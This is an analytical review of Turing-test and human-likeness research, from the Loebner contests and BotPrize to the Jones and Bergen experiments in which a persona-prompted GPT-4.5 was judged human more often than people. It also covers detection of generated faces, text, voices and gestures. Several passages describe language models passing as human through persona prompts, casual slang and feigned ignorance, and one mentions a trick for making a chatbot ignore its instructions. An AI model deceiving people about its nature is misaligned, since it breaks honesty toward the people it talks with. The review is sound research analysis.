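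The readers' comments are more useful than their totals. One eleven-year-old boy thought the male foil was a machine "because he knows a lot", and another thought so because the answers sounded very intelligent. The same thing had happened to Clay twelve years earlier, with a different subject. Shah and Henry suggested that boredom or tiredness might also make foils write in a stiff, machine-like way, but they measured neither, so this remains a guess.

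Judges may not know that they have misidentified someone. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, re-examined nine tests from the 2008 Loebner final, in which the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students had served as invited judges. The group identified their interlocutors correctly less than 56% of the time, mistaking people for machines and machines for people, and then published an evaluation that assumed their wrong verdicts were right. If a judge who has mistaken a person for a machine later describes how machines talk, some of the examples will come from people.

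A foil who tries to seem human can do much better. The Loebner contest also gave a "Most Human Human" award to the person judges had least trouble identifying as human. Brian Christian won it in 2009 while researching a book, and explained his method in Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?*. He filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. No judge took him for a computer. Christian had thought about what judges were looking for, whereas Clay told Seibel that she didn't worry about people judging her humanity and just wanted to talk about Shakespeare. Contests with unprepared foils compare programs designed to seem human with people who have made no special effort to do so.

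### What the Bletchley Park transcripts can explain

The largest collection of such cases comes from tests that Warwick, Huma Shah and colleagues held at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012. Shah, Warwick and colleagues report in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* that 30 judges met five programs and 25 human foils in five-minute tests. The organisers asked the foils to be themselves, not to help the programs by sounding like machines, and not to reveal their identities. Warwick and Shah add in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that the foils received no payment or other incentive.

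In 60 of the tests, a judge questioned a program and a person side by side. Judges called the program human in eight of them. In four of these they called both parties human, and in the other four, about 7% of the 60 tests, they took the program for a person and the person for a program. Programs did slightly better in one-to-one tests, where judges called them human in 5 of 30 and were unsure in 2 more.

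Warwick and Shah published several conversations in which a judge had classed a person as a machine, and suggested reasons:

| What the person did | Suggested reason for the verdict |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have no name and never to have been to Bletchley Park | The answers were bland and gave nothing away |
| Joked about *The Good Life*, a British television comedy from the 1970s | The judge didn't know the programme |
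| Took "familiar" in a sexual sense when a judge asked about an Italian word | The judge didn't know that meaning |
| Talked about rock bands and the film *Ghost in the Shell* | The man and the teenage judge belonged to different generations |

Warwick himself made the joke about *The Good Life*. None of his six judges classed him as human. Shah had once had a similar experience when someone compared her conversation with a chatbot's.

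Three of the four reasons concern something the foil knew and the judge didn't. This suggests that judges may be measuring how much a person resembles them rather than people in general. The rules may also have contributed to the first case. A foil who has promised to hide their identity and is then asked for a name has to refuse, invent one or say something odd.

However, Warwick and Shah inferred these reasons from the transcripts, and the judges had only filled in score sheets. Other conversations from the same day fit the opposite explanations equally well. One program mentioned a band called Dread the Fear, which the judge had plainly never heard of, and the judge classed the program as definitely human. Warwick and Shah thought this apparent specialist knowledge had probably helped it. Another program gave bland answers, almost always "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and its judge called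 it human too. A third said it had no true sense of colour and could only see RGB values, the numbers computers use for colours, and its judge was certain it was a person.

Judges may therefore answer either "human" or "machine" after an obscure reference or a dull reply. Testing whether obscurity makes people seem like machines would require comparing how often judges answered "machine" with and without it, across all the conversations and not just the surprising ones. *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, a later paper by Warwick and Shah on the same event, also examines a selection of transcripts in which judges mistook foils for machines. Such a selection is a good source of hypotheses, but it leaves out every foil who made an obscure joke and was recognised as human.

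How organisers count these errors can also change a machine's score. At the Royal Society in 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, scored 33% and passed the 30% mark that Warwick and Shah had adopted from Turing's forecast. They note that it would have scored 45% if they had also counted cases where the judge failed to recognise the human. The extra points would have come from the human foils' performance. Like PARRY's persona, Goostman's gave the program an excuse for strange answers and gaps in its knowledge, since it was supposedly a boy writing in a foreign language.

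### BotPrize 2012

Game-playing programs, or bots, did better against people than any of these chatbots. In the BotPrize, a contest held in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, each player carried a "judging gun" besides the usual weapons, for tagging opponents as human or bot. UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, written by Mihai Polceanu, shared the prize in 2012. According to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012), both had a humanness rating of 52%, compared with an average of 40% for the human players.

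News coverage emphasized that the bots had fooled players more than half the time, but a bot needed only 40% to match the human average. Treating the ratings as the share of "human" verdicts gives a d′ of about −0.30, a slightly smaller reversal than Miller and colleagues found with faces. This figure is rough because one or two eccentric players could have moved the human average a long way. GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test* lists only four human players in the final leg, along with four of the game's own bots and six entrants.

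On that count, each player faced three people and ten bots, so "bot" was usually the safer guess. UT Austin, however, says that people and bots were about equal in number. A shortage of people could explain why the human players scored below 50%, but not why two bots outscored them. Part of the reason may be that the bots' designers were competing for a prize for seeming human, while the human players were trying to win a shooting match.

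The designers did this partly by making the bots worse at the game. Researchers told Discover (*In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human*, 2012) that the bots succeeded because they were imperfect players. Kotaku Australia mentions that they held grudges, chasing an enemy even when it wasn't the best move. These habits could help a bot pass as human either because people play like that or because players expect a bot to be efficient and unforgiving, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

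Polceanu's paper, *MirrorBot*, attributes the bot's rating of 52.2%, the highest in the contest's five years, to mirroring, in which the bot copied the behaviour of the player it met. At Bletchley Park, foils seem to have been more likely to be judged machines when they had too little in common with a judge. MirrorBot avoided this problem by behaving like each judge it met. A person might copy one opponent for a while but would be unlikely to copy everyone, so anybody who watched the bot meet several players could have noticed the difference. Each judge mostly saw a single encounter, in which the bot looked responsive. Mirroring is therefore a plausible reason for the high score, but the ratings can't separate its effect from those of the bot's other habits.

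## Live conversation experiments

Cameron Jones, Ben Bergen and their colleagues avoided some weaknesses of the contests by running Turing tests as controlled experiments, with hundreds of participants, random assignment and hypotheses that they registered before collecting data. The most important is the one in which GPT-4.5 won 73% of trials, which first appeared as a preprint in March 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer test and discusses why a machine might outscore people.

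### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 paid participants from Prolific, an online research site. Each participant played eight rounds in random order, four as a judge and four as a human foil. The judge exchanged messages of up to 300 characters with a foil and a machine, in two panels on the same screen. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, judges chose which one they thought was human, recorded their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the machines' replies based on message length, because instant replies would have been an easy clue.

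Participants played 1,023 games. The median conversation had only eight messages, so a typical foil had about four replies to seem human while the judge held a second conversation.

Even without a persona prompt, the language models were told to convince the judge that they were human. They also had the rules of the game, recent news and some knowledge that participants would share, such as which courses the students could take. The persona prompt, which had scored best in a pilot study, added a description of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and wrote casually. Each judge met GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 with this prompt, one of those two models without it, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA.

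| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, online workers | Win rate, overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.14 |

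The d′ values are calculated from the overall win rates with the forced-choice formula. For GPT-4.5 in its persona, d′ is nearly as far from zero as it is for ELIZA, but in the opposite direction. Judges therefore separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as sharply as they did ELIZA, but they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

A win rate above 50% still counts as passing this test of indistinguishability because the registered criterion only required a rate that was not significantly below 50%, with no upper limit. This criterion is also easier to meet in a small sample. Among online workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt won 42% of 76 games, which was not significantly below chance, but the same rate over 300 games would have been. Jones and Bergen also registered the stronger hypothesis that the machines would win more than half of their games, and GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt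 did so in both populations.

LLaMa's overall 56% combines a clear lead over the online workers with a slight deficit against the students. The two populations are worth looking at separately because averaging them makes the result look close to parity.

Students correctly identified the person more often than online workers did, whichever of the six machines was in the comparison. Shared slang and local knowledge may have helped them a little. Jones and Bergen found that students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the other party to say something taboo. But the students did better with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions is unlikely to be the main explanation.

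Another possibility is that the students were better foils. Their average age was 21, close to that of the persona, whereas the online workers averaged 39. If judges expected a young, casual writer, the older foils would have been at a disadvantage. This can't explain everything, because the students also did better against ELIZA and GPT-4o, which had no such persona. Each population supplied its own judges and foils, so the results cannot separate good judging from convincing foils. An experiment could separate them by having each population judge the other's foils.

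### Tripling the time limit

To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen had 205 new online workers play 396 games that all ran for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models met the criterion for passing, although GPT-5's lead over people was only just statistically significant.

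The fall from 73% to 59% does not isolate the effect of the extra time, because the model also changed. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but both are about ten percentage points, which suggests that more time helped judges a little.

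This counts against the simplest account based on typicality. If judges gave the machine credit for each typical reply and ignored everything else, its lead should have grown as the conversation continued, as it did for the imaginary machine that always chooses A. But judges may have made up their minds early. The median conversation in the long games had 22 messages, and judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those with fewer.

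In the five-minute games, judges' verdicts were less accurate after longer conversations with ELIZA. Judges could stop whenever they liked, and those who had already recognised a machine had little reason to carry on, so the pattern probably doesn't mean that ELIZA became more convincing.

### What judges asked and what they noticed

Jones and Bergen classified the judges' strategies, allowing more than one per game. Judges made small talk about daily life or personal details in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and directly asked whether the other party was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined judges asking about poetry, chess and arithmetic.

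The reasons judges gave were similar. The most common concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typing mistake, and the flow of the conversation (23%), such as one party avoiding questions. Many could only report a feeling. A high win rate is weak evidence of intelligence in Turing's sense, because most judges didn't test it. As expected, the results also confirm that five minutes of chat covers too little of what the test is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation).

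The most successful judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions. Few judges did this, and Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may have been more skilful in other ways. Verdicts based on a lack of knowledge in one of the participants were also among the most accurate. One judge chose the person because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". To match people in this respect, a language model has to withhold information it could provide.

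Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, which reverses an earlier finding. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had judges talk to one party at a time, and those who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, well above average. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and formats, and judges chose their own questions. Still, the reversal is consistent with these questions no longer helping judges identify machines. Language models learn from a great deal of writing about love, grief and the weather, so it makes sense that they can now imitate it.

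### ELIZA level with GPT-4o

Judges passed Jones and Bergen's attention check by identifying the person in 77% of trials against ELIZA. But the same figure is a problem for using win rates to compare machines. One way to validate a test is a known-groups check, which compares the scores of groups known to differ in what the test is meant to measure. A reading test would fail this check if ten-year-olds did as well as university students.

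ELIZA, a script from the 1960s, matches keywords and rearranges what the user has typed, while GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, can hold a conversation about almost anything. Yet ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games and GPT-4o won 27 of 125. With so few games, GPT-4o's true win rate could be eight or nine percentage points higher than ELIZA's, but even that lead would be tiny compared with the difference in what they can do, so the test isn't measuring conversational ability.

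Other comparisons were similarly close. In Jones and Bergen's first public test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA scored 22% and GPT-3.5 scored 20%. In their 2024 study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both played a casual young person and scored 50% and 54%. The difference was not significant, although GPT-4 was a much more capable model.

Some tests do rank the machines in the expected order. In a study by Rathi and colleagues, people reading transcripts judged ELIZA to be human 12% of the time and GPT-4o with minimal instructions 30% of the time. But giving the same GPT-4o model a few paragraphs of instructions describing a persona raised its score to 84%. That 54-point gain is three times the 18-point gap between ELIZA and GPT-4o with minimal instructions, so the score mostly reflects how the machine presents itself.

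The failed check is less damaging if the evaluation is meant to measure resemblance to people. ELIZA loses the thread of a conversation, and GPT-4o tends to sound like an assistant unless told not to. They could be equally unlike people for different reasons, in which case a tie would be correct. But a developer can't tell from the win rate alone that the reasons differ, so it's a poor guide to what to fix.

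### The argument about superficial tricks

Because the persona prompt affected the results, one could object that GPT-4.5 won through superficial tricks, such as using grammar and vocabulary that judges don't associate with AI. Jones and Bergen accept that style played a part, but argue that although a machine can fail for superficial reasons, it can't succeed by tricks alone, because judges compare it directly with a real person in each trial.

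The first half of this conclusion is well supported. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 can converse fluently, yet both usually lost when given only basic instructions. The second half is doubtful, as the earlier example of an imaginary machine that always chooses A showed. If judges treat slang as a sign of humanity and the machine uses more slang than the foil, a direct comparison will help the machine.

*Cultural Competence in Context* describes a test in Finland in which 36 participants each acted as judge and respondent at once. Judges typed a question in Finnish, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2 side by side, picked the one they thought was human and gave a reason. They performed at chance. The researchers had predicted that judges would identify the model, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the formal language.

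Their question-by-question verdicts show why. The researchers sorted 178 verdicts by the kind of evidence the judge had used and scored each kind with the same ratio as the final assessments, where zero means chance. Verdicts based on memories, feelings and tastes scored 0.14, those based on what language models can and cannot do scored 0.29, and those based on language scored −0.35. The categories are rough, because the two researchers initially agreed on them only moderately well, but colloquial Finnish clearly misled the judges. In the 23 verdicts where they took it as a sign of the human answer, they were right twice, wrong 15 times, and too unsure for the verdict to count six times.

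One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The person recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen, while ChatGPT advised worrying less about what others think. The person's answer was more specific and arguably more human, but the judge chose ChatGPT as the human because it had left out a comma and used a spoken form of a verb.

These verdicts show that a superficial feature can make a machine seem more human than a real person in a direct comparison. They don't show that style always has this effect, because ChatGPT only matched people overall. The researchers also told ChatGPT how long each human answer was so that it could match the length, which removed another possible clue.

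Jones and Bergen's argument is partly right. Slang would not have been enough for ELIZA to win, because ELIZA cannot keep up a conversation, so GPT-4.5 must have needed real linguistic ability. But the people it competed against had that ability too, so it can explain why GPT-4.5 drew level with them but not why it did better. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. The rise to 50% may well reflect greater resemblance to people, since an assistant's usual manner is unlike most people's. The remaining 23 percentage points need another explanation, and style is a good candidate.

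Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. The Finnish result suggests that a newer model can write its own instructions when asked. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role description, which called for short, casual and slightly imperfect answers, much like the persona that had worked for GPT-4.5.

### What the human foils were trying to do

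The Bletchley Park organisers had asked their foils to be themselves, but Jones and Bergen had theirs compete with the machine to appear human, so indifference is a less likely explanation for these foils' low scores. The foils also took turns as judges, which gave them some idea of what a judge sees. But nobody told them what kind of person judges tend to find convincing, whereas GPT-4.5 was given a description that had already proved effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the machine if they too had played an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang, in which case coaching explains part of the gap.

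Trying to seem human doesn't necessarily make a person more convincing. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 study, the human foils also had instructions to persuade the judge that they were human. When judges decided that a person or a GPT model was a machine, they most often said that it was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. A foil who exaggerates to seem human may therefore be mistaken for a machine, as may one who makes no effort and seems to lack personality.

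Ordinary behaviour can also lead judges to mistake a person for an AI. One judge in the student experiment that Rathi and colleagues drew on was completely confident that a person was an AI, and asked, "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving". The person may really have brought them. A language model isn't limited to describing a real life and can invent a more plausible one.

Jones and Bergen also defend the above-human score by arguing that people differ in how human they seem, so if two people competed, one might usually win. A machine could then outscore most people, just as it could write better code than most people. This is reasonable if the test measures skill at seeming human. But an average person would win half of their games against other people, so a machine that wins 73%, as GPT-4.5 did, is not like an average person in this respect. Pairing people with other people would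 show how many people, if any, win that often.

### Earlier and later live tests

Above-human scores are recent in live tests. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 study, 500 online workers each played one game, and real people were still judged human more often than GPT-4. The published version, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added a replication with students, in which judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time when it had the casual persona, compared with 71% for people. That gives a d′ of about −0.19, a much smaller reversal than GPT-4.5 showed a little later.

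In 2024, Jones and Bergen expected people to be mistaken for machines more often as confidence in AI grew, but the results so far don't show this. Judges called people human 66% of the time in the 2023 test, 67% in the 2024 study and 71% in the student replication. The best machine's score rose from just under 50% to 77%. The studies recruited different kinds of participants, so small changes mean little, but machines seem to have overtaken people mainly because their own scores rose.

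It is also unclear whether experience helps judges. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. Neither the 2024 study nor the three-party experiment found a consistent benefit from knowledge or from regular use of chatbots.

Other tests have been less favourable to machines. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests in which judges detected older language models more than 90% of the time. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a persona. Players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when they met a machine. Machines therefore passed as human in 40% of their games, well below the rate for people, which must have been above 68%.

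*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports a test in which 17 people and 19 language models held timed group discussions and all judged one another. Participants occasionally mistook the models for people. A group discussion gives judges several people and machines to compare, which may make it harder for one persona to stand out as the most human, but a test with only 17 people is too small to establish that.

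Jones and Bergen's design already gave judges a limited chance to compare machines, because each judge met the same introverted persona twice, once with GPT-4.5 and once with LLaMa. A judge who noticed the similarity could have become wary. But judges got no feedback, so one who had accepted the first as human might equally have taken the similarity as a sign that the second was human too.

### Transcript readers and machine judges

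In a live test, judges decide what to ask as well as how to interpret the answers. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) separated these tasks with a displaced test, in which people who had not taken part in the earlier games judged their transcripts. It also used an inverted test, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the transcripts. The human readers and the two models were less accurate than the live judges, and both groups called the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did real people.

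The first study probably exaggerated the value of live questioning, or at least of the questions that ordinary judges think to ask. Its readers were about 16 percentage points less accurate than its live judges, but the two groups came from different populations. In their later replication, Rathi and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of students and gave 50 readers 50 transcripts each. The readers were right 60% of the time and the live judges 64%, a difference small enough to be chance.

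The replication also shows that judges' errors are not random. If their mistakes were independent, two judges who are right 64% and 60% of the time would agree on about 53% of transcripts, but readers agreed with the original judges on 68%. Readers and judges seem to have shared ideas about who looked human, even when those ideas were wrong. A machine can consistently outscore people only if judges share such mistaken ideas.

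GPT-4o did worse as a judge than either group. It called 81% of the transcripts human and was right 49% of the time. It judged its own casual persona to be human in 95% of cases and real people in 92%, often citing an informal tone as a reason. Replacing human judges with a language model didn't remove the bias.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why judges might fail to tell machines from people: the text contains no useful difference, or the judges misread a difference that is there. GPT-4.5's lead over people rules out the first. A later study, *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much the judges missed by testing automated judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party experiment. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, picked the person 89% of the time, and the persona prompt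 made little difference to its accuracy. The original judges were right in 55% of these games overall and in only 40% of those with a persona.

Hager and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the machines from the foils by how often each word appeared in the witnesses' messages. It was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. A small language model trained on the full conversations was right 78% of the time. The machines therefore differed from the foils in more than their slang, although judges may still have relied on slang.

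However, a detector can be accurate because it recognises the output of familiar machines, without measuring how closely that output resembles human behaviour. GPTZero picked the person over ELIZA only 59% of the time, because ELIZA's output lacks the statistical patterns that GPTZero uses to identify text from language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time, but their accuracy fell to 59% and 58% against models with the persona prompt. Both were also newer than the models they judged, and Hager and colleagues note that their training data may have included similar output.

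## Ratings of recorded material: faces, voices, text and gestures

In a live test, every judge has a different conversation, so it is hard to tell which part led to the verdict. Photographs, recordings and written passages are the same for every judge, so researchers can collect many verdicts on each item, measure its features separately and work out which features the judges relied on. The drawbacks are that judges can't ask questions and that somebody has to choose which items they see.

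### Computer-made faces

Miller and colleagues used this approach to explain why participants in their experiment called computer-made White faces human more often than photographs of real people (65.9% against 51.1%). Earlier studies had found hints of the same reversal, although one of them used faces chosen for their realism. Miller and colleagues gave the first full account, with a theory of the reversal and a test of which features explained it.

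StyleGAN2, the software that made the faces, is a generative adversarial network. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes such software as two competing networks. One makes face-like images and the other classifies images as real or generated, so the first learns to make increasingly realistic faces.

The participants were all White Americans, and each saw 50 generated faces and 50 photographs. Two other researchers, Nightingale and Farid, had assembled the set for an earlier study. They had matched each photograph to a generated face in features such as sex, posture and expression, and had excluded generated faces with obvious faults. The three faces that participants most often judged human were all generated, and 93% of the people who saw one of them thought it was human. Four of the five faces they most often judged generated were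 photographs.

Participants also rated their confidence in each verdict. Those who were more confident made more mistakes on computer-made faces (a correlation of 0.39) but fewer on photographs (−0.24). Both correlations would appear if confident people were more likely to answer "human", which is always wrong for a generated face and always right for a photograph. This explanation is simpler than the one Miller and colleagues give for the first correlation, a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

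A second measure of insight, which accounts for people who report high confidence in everything, was negative for 59% of participants, meaning that they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. This result is harder to dismiss, but we would expect it if people consistently followed a misleading cue, because the more strongly a face showed the cue, the more confident and the more likely to be wrong they would be.

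When Miller and colleagues reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's experiment, they found the reversal only for White faces. Participants called 69.5% of the generated White faces human, compared with 52.2% of the photographs. For non-White faces the rates were about the same, at 50.5% and 51.3%. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training pictures showed White people, so Miller and colleagues suggest that it became especially good at generating White faces. Nobody has tested this by comparing StyleGAN2 with a network trained on equal numbers of each group. However, the screening for faults can't explain why only White faces had an advantage, because all the generated faces were screened the same way.

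### Face-space theory

The explanation draws on face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. The theory treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. It doesn't specify the dimensions, but one could imagine them as measurements such as nose width or the distance between the eyes. The average face lies at the centre, and more unusual faces lie further out. Faces near the centre have many close neighbours, so people confuse them easily and remember them poorly, but also find them familiar and attractive. Miller and colleagues expected StyleGAN2's bias towards common features to put its faces closer to the centre than real ones.

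When faces vary along many dimensions, a face can be too average overall without any single feature looking odd. In an invented example, faces vary independently along 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of one on each. Real faces then lie about seven units from the centre, because their squared deviations add up to about 50, and only around one in a thousand lies within five units. If a generator's faces varied half as much on every dimension, they would lie about 3.5 units from the centre, where there are practically no real faces. Someone who checked the nose, eyes and chin separately would still find each one ordinary. The machine that always chooses A has the same problem, except that with a face, the viewer sees all the features at once.

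### The lens model

To find out which features misled people, Miller and colleagues used a lens model, an idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Judges can't directly observe whether a face belongs to a real person, so they infer it from visible cues (the "lens"). Cue validity is whether a cue differs between real and computer-made faces, and cue use is whether it makes judges more or less likely to answer "human". Judges may ignore a valid cue or rely on a useless one. They may also take a valid cue as a sign of the wrong kind of face, which leads them to the wrong answer.

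To measure validity, the researchers needed ratings from people who weren't trying to spot fakes. Each of 610 new participants rated the faces on one of 14 attributes, such as smoothness of skin or how alive the eyes looked. Nobody told these raters that some faces were computer-made, and the researchers excluded the 44 people who guessed. They then compared each face's average rating on every attribute, from about twenty people, with the percentage of participants in the first experiment who had called it human. Together, the 14 attributes accounted for 62% of the variation in that percentage.

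The last step is to multiply each cue's validity (its link to being real) by its use (its link to being judged human). Real faces were less proportional than generated ones, but judges called proportional faces human more often. Validity was therefore negative and use positive, which gives a negative product and means that the cue misled judges. Real faces were also less symmetrical, and judges treated symmetry as a sign of a computer. Both links were negative, so the product was positive and the cue helped judges.

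| Cue | Generated faces compared with real ones | How judges used the cue | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | More proportional | As a sign of a human | −0.47 |
| Familiarity | More familiar | As a sign of a human | −0.11 |
| Memorability | Less memorable | As a sign of a computer | −0.10 |
| Distinctiveness | Less distinctive | Hardly at all | 0.00 |
| Consistent lighting | More consistent | As a sign of a computer | 0.07 |
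| Symmetry | More symmetrical | As a sign of a computer | 0.15 |
| Attractiveness | More attractive | As a sign of a computer | 0.15 |

The total effect on this scale was −0.41, where zero would mean that judges called real and generated faces human equally often. An effect of −0.22 remained after adjustment for all 14 attributes. The attributes therefore account for about −0.19, or slightly less than half, once the helpful cues have offset the misleading ones. Miller and colleagues say that the attributes explain most of the reversal, which seems too strong.

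The support for face-space theory is also mixed. Raters found the generated faces more average, as the theory predicted, but judges made almost no use of averageness. Miller and colleagues also took distinctiveness, familiarity, memorability and attractiveness from the theory. Two of these four attributes misled judges and one helped them, so their combined contribution was only about −0.06. Proportion had the largest effect, and it was included because participants in the first experiment had mentioned it. But a well-proportioned face may be much like an average one, and a model like this cannot reliably separate the effects of overlapping attributes. Typicality is still a plausible explanation, but a better test would change one cue in a picture and keep everything else the same.

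The judges' errors came from not knowing whether each cue indicated a real face or a fake one, rather than from a lack of information. Miller and colleagues trained a classifier on the same 14 ratings and tested it on faces it had not seen in training. It was right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the best human participant. The classifier had an advantage, because it learned from labelled examples and each rating was an average over many people. Still, the impressions of ordinary people who had no idea that some of the faces were fake contained enough information to identify nearly all the fakes.

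### Newer image generators

Many newer image generators use diffusion, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants judged real faces to be real more often than diffusion-made ones, the opposite of the result with StyleGAN2. The set included Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces, so either the new kind of generator or the wider range of faces could explain the reversal.

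The same paper questions whether averageness explains the earlier reversal, citing evidence that closeness to the average face doesn't reliably predict how realistic a synthetic face seems. But its own result fits that explanation. Raters found the real faces less distinctive than the diffusion-made ones, so in both studies people more often took the more average group to be real.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a web experiment with 120 deliberately difficult images. Some were photographs, and the others were carefully selected pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. In 233 sessions of 20 images each, people were right 54% of the time. If half the images were photographs, people called the Midjourney pictures real slightly less often than the photographs, by about eight percentage points.

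Hand-picking generated images considerably affects how accurately people tell them from real ones. Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected almost 750,000 judgements from 50,444 people on 450 diffusion-generated images and 149 real ones. Accuracy depended on whether a person had curated the generated images, how complex the scene was, what kinds of fault the image had and how long people could look at it.

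A score for selected images therefore depends on both the generator and the person who selected them. Miller and colleagues argue that screening the faces in their study was justified because people who use such pictures online, including fraudsters, screen them too. This is a good argument if the aim is to predict how many people a fake profile will deceive, but a poor one if the aim is to find out how closely a generator's usual output resembles photographs.

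### Self-descriptions and poems

Readers make similar mistakes about text, and researchers have exploited them. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants read self-descriptions like those people write for dating, job and home-sharing sites. Participants couldn't tell which ones a language model had written. They associated first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics with human authors, although these weren't reliable signs.

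The researchers then showed that a model could use these mistaken beliefs to produce text that readers judged human more often than text by real people. This is better evidence about causes than the lens model provides for faces, because Jakesch and colleagues used the cues to predict what new readers would think, whereas Miller and colleagues explained verdicts they already had.

The clearest sign that judges reward quality comes from poetry. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked non-experts to distinguish poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations. They were right only 46.6% of the time, because they called the imitations human more often than the real poems. They also rated the imitations higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, which contributed to the mistake. Porter and Machery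 suggest that the imitations were simpler and easier to enjoy, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence.

The study compared ChatGPT's poems with those of famous poets, who are some of the least typical writers in the language. It included no poems by ordinary people, so ChatGPT's higher scores don't mean that it writes poems like an ordinary person. Testing ordinary writers would be useful because, if readers were rewarding simplicity, competent greeting-card verse might also have outscored the famous poets.

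### Synthetic voices

The evidence on voices is more mixed. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that clones of particular people's voices could sound as real as recordings, but not more so. It describes a theory, similar to face-space theory, that listeners judge how natural a voice is by its distance from a prototypical human voice. On this theory, a synthetic voice could seem more natural than nearly any real one if it were closer to the prototype. There is no particular reason to expect this of a clone, because it also copies whatever is unusual about the original speaker. But the researchers found that voices made without a specific human original didn't sound more real than recordings either, although these seem more likely to approach the prototype.

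In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of recorded mindfulness exercises, listeners tended to rate trained AI voices as human when no label identified them as AI. The researchers suggest that this may be the same reversal Miller and colleagues found with faces, and that the calm of the synthetic voices suited the exercises. If so, the ratings partly reflect how well a voice suits its task, which is separate from how human it is.

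Developers of speech software have also reported above-human scores. Li, Han and colleagues (2023), in *StyleTTS 2*, found that native English speakers rated their system's speech above recordings from audiobooks by a single reader. In a second collection, with many speakers, the system only matched the recordings. The researchers suggested that cutting the audiobooks into short passages had made the real readings seem unnatural. A reader's tone depends on what came before in the story, so a sentence from the middle can sound odd on its own.

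### Gestures that look human in silence

Research on gestures has a similar problem with its human benchmark. Researchers try to generate body movements for an animated character from a recording of speech. They compare the results with a real person's movements, recorded by motion capture and replayed on the same character. Since 2020, a series of contests called the GENEA Challenges (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) has given all teams the same data and displayed their results in the same way.

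In the 2022 challenge, viewers watched silent clips and rated how human-like the movements were from 0 to 100. According to *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), the best system had a median rating of 71 in full-body clips, compared with 70 for motion capture of real people. In upper-body clips, the medians were 69 for the best system and 63 for motion capture. However, all the synthetic motion matched the speech far less well than the motion capture did.

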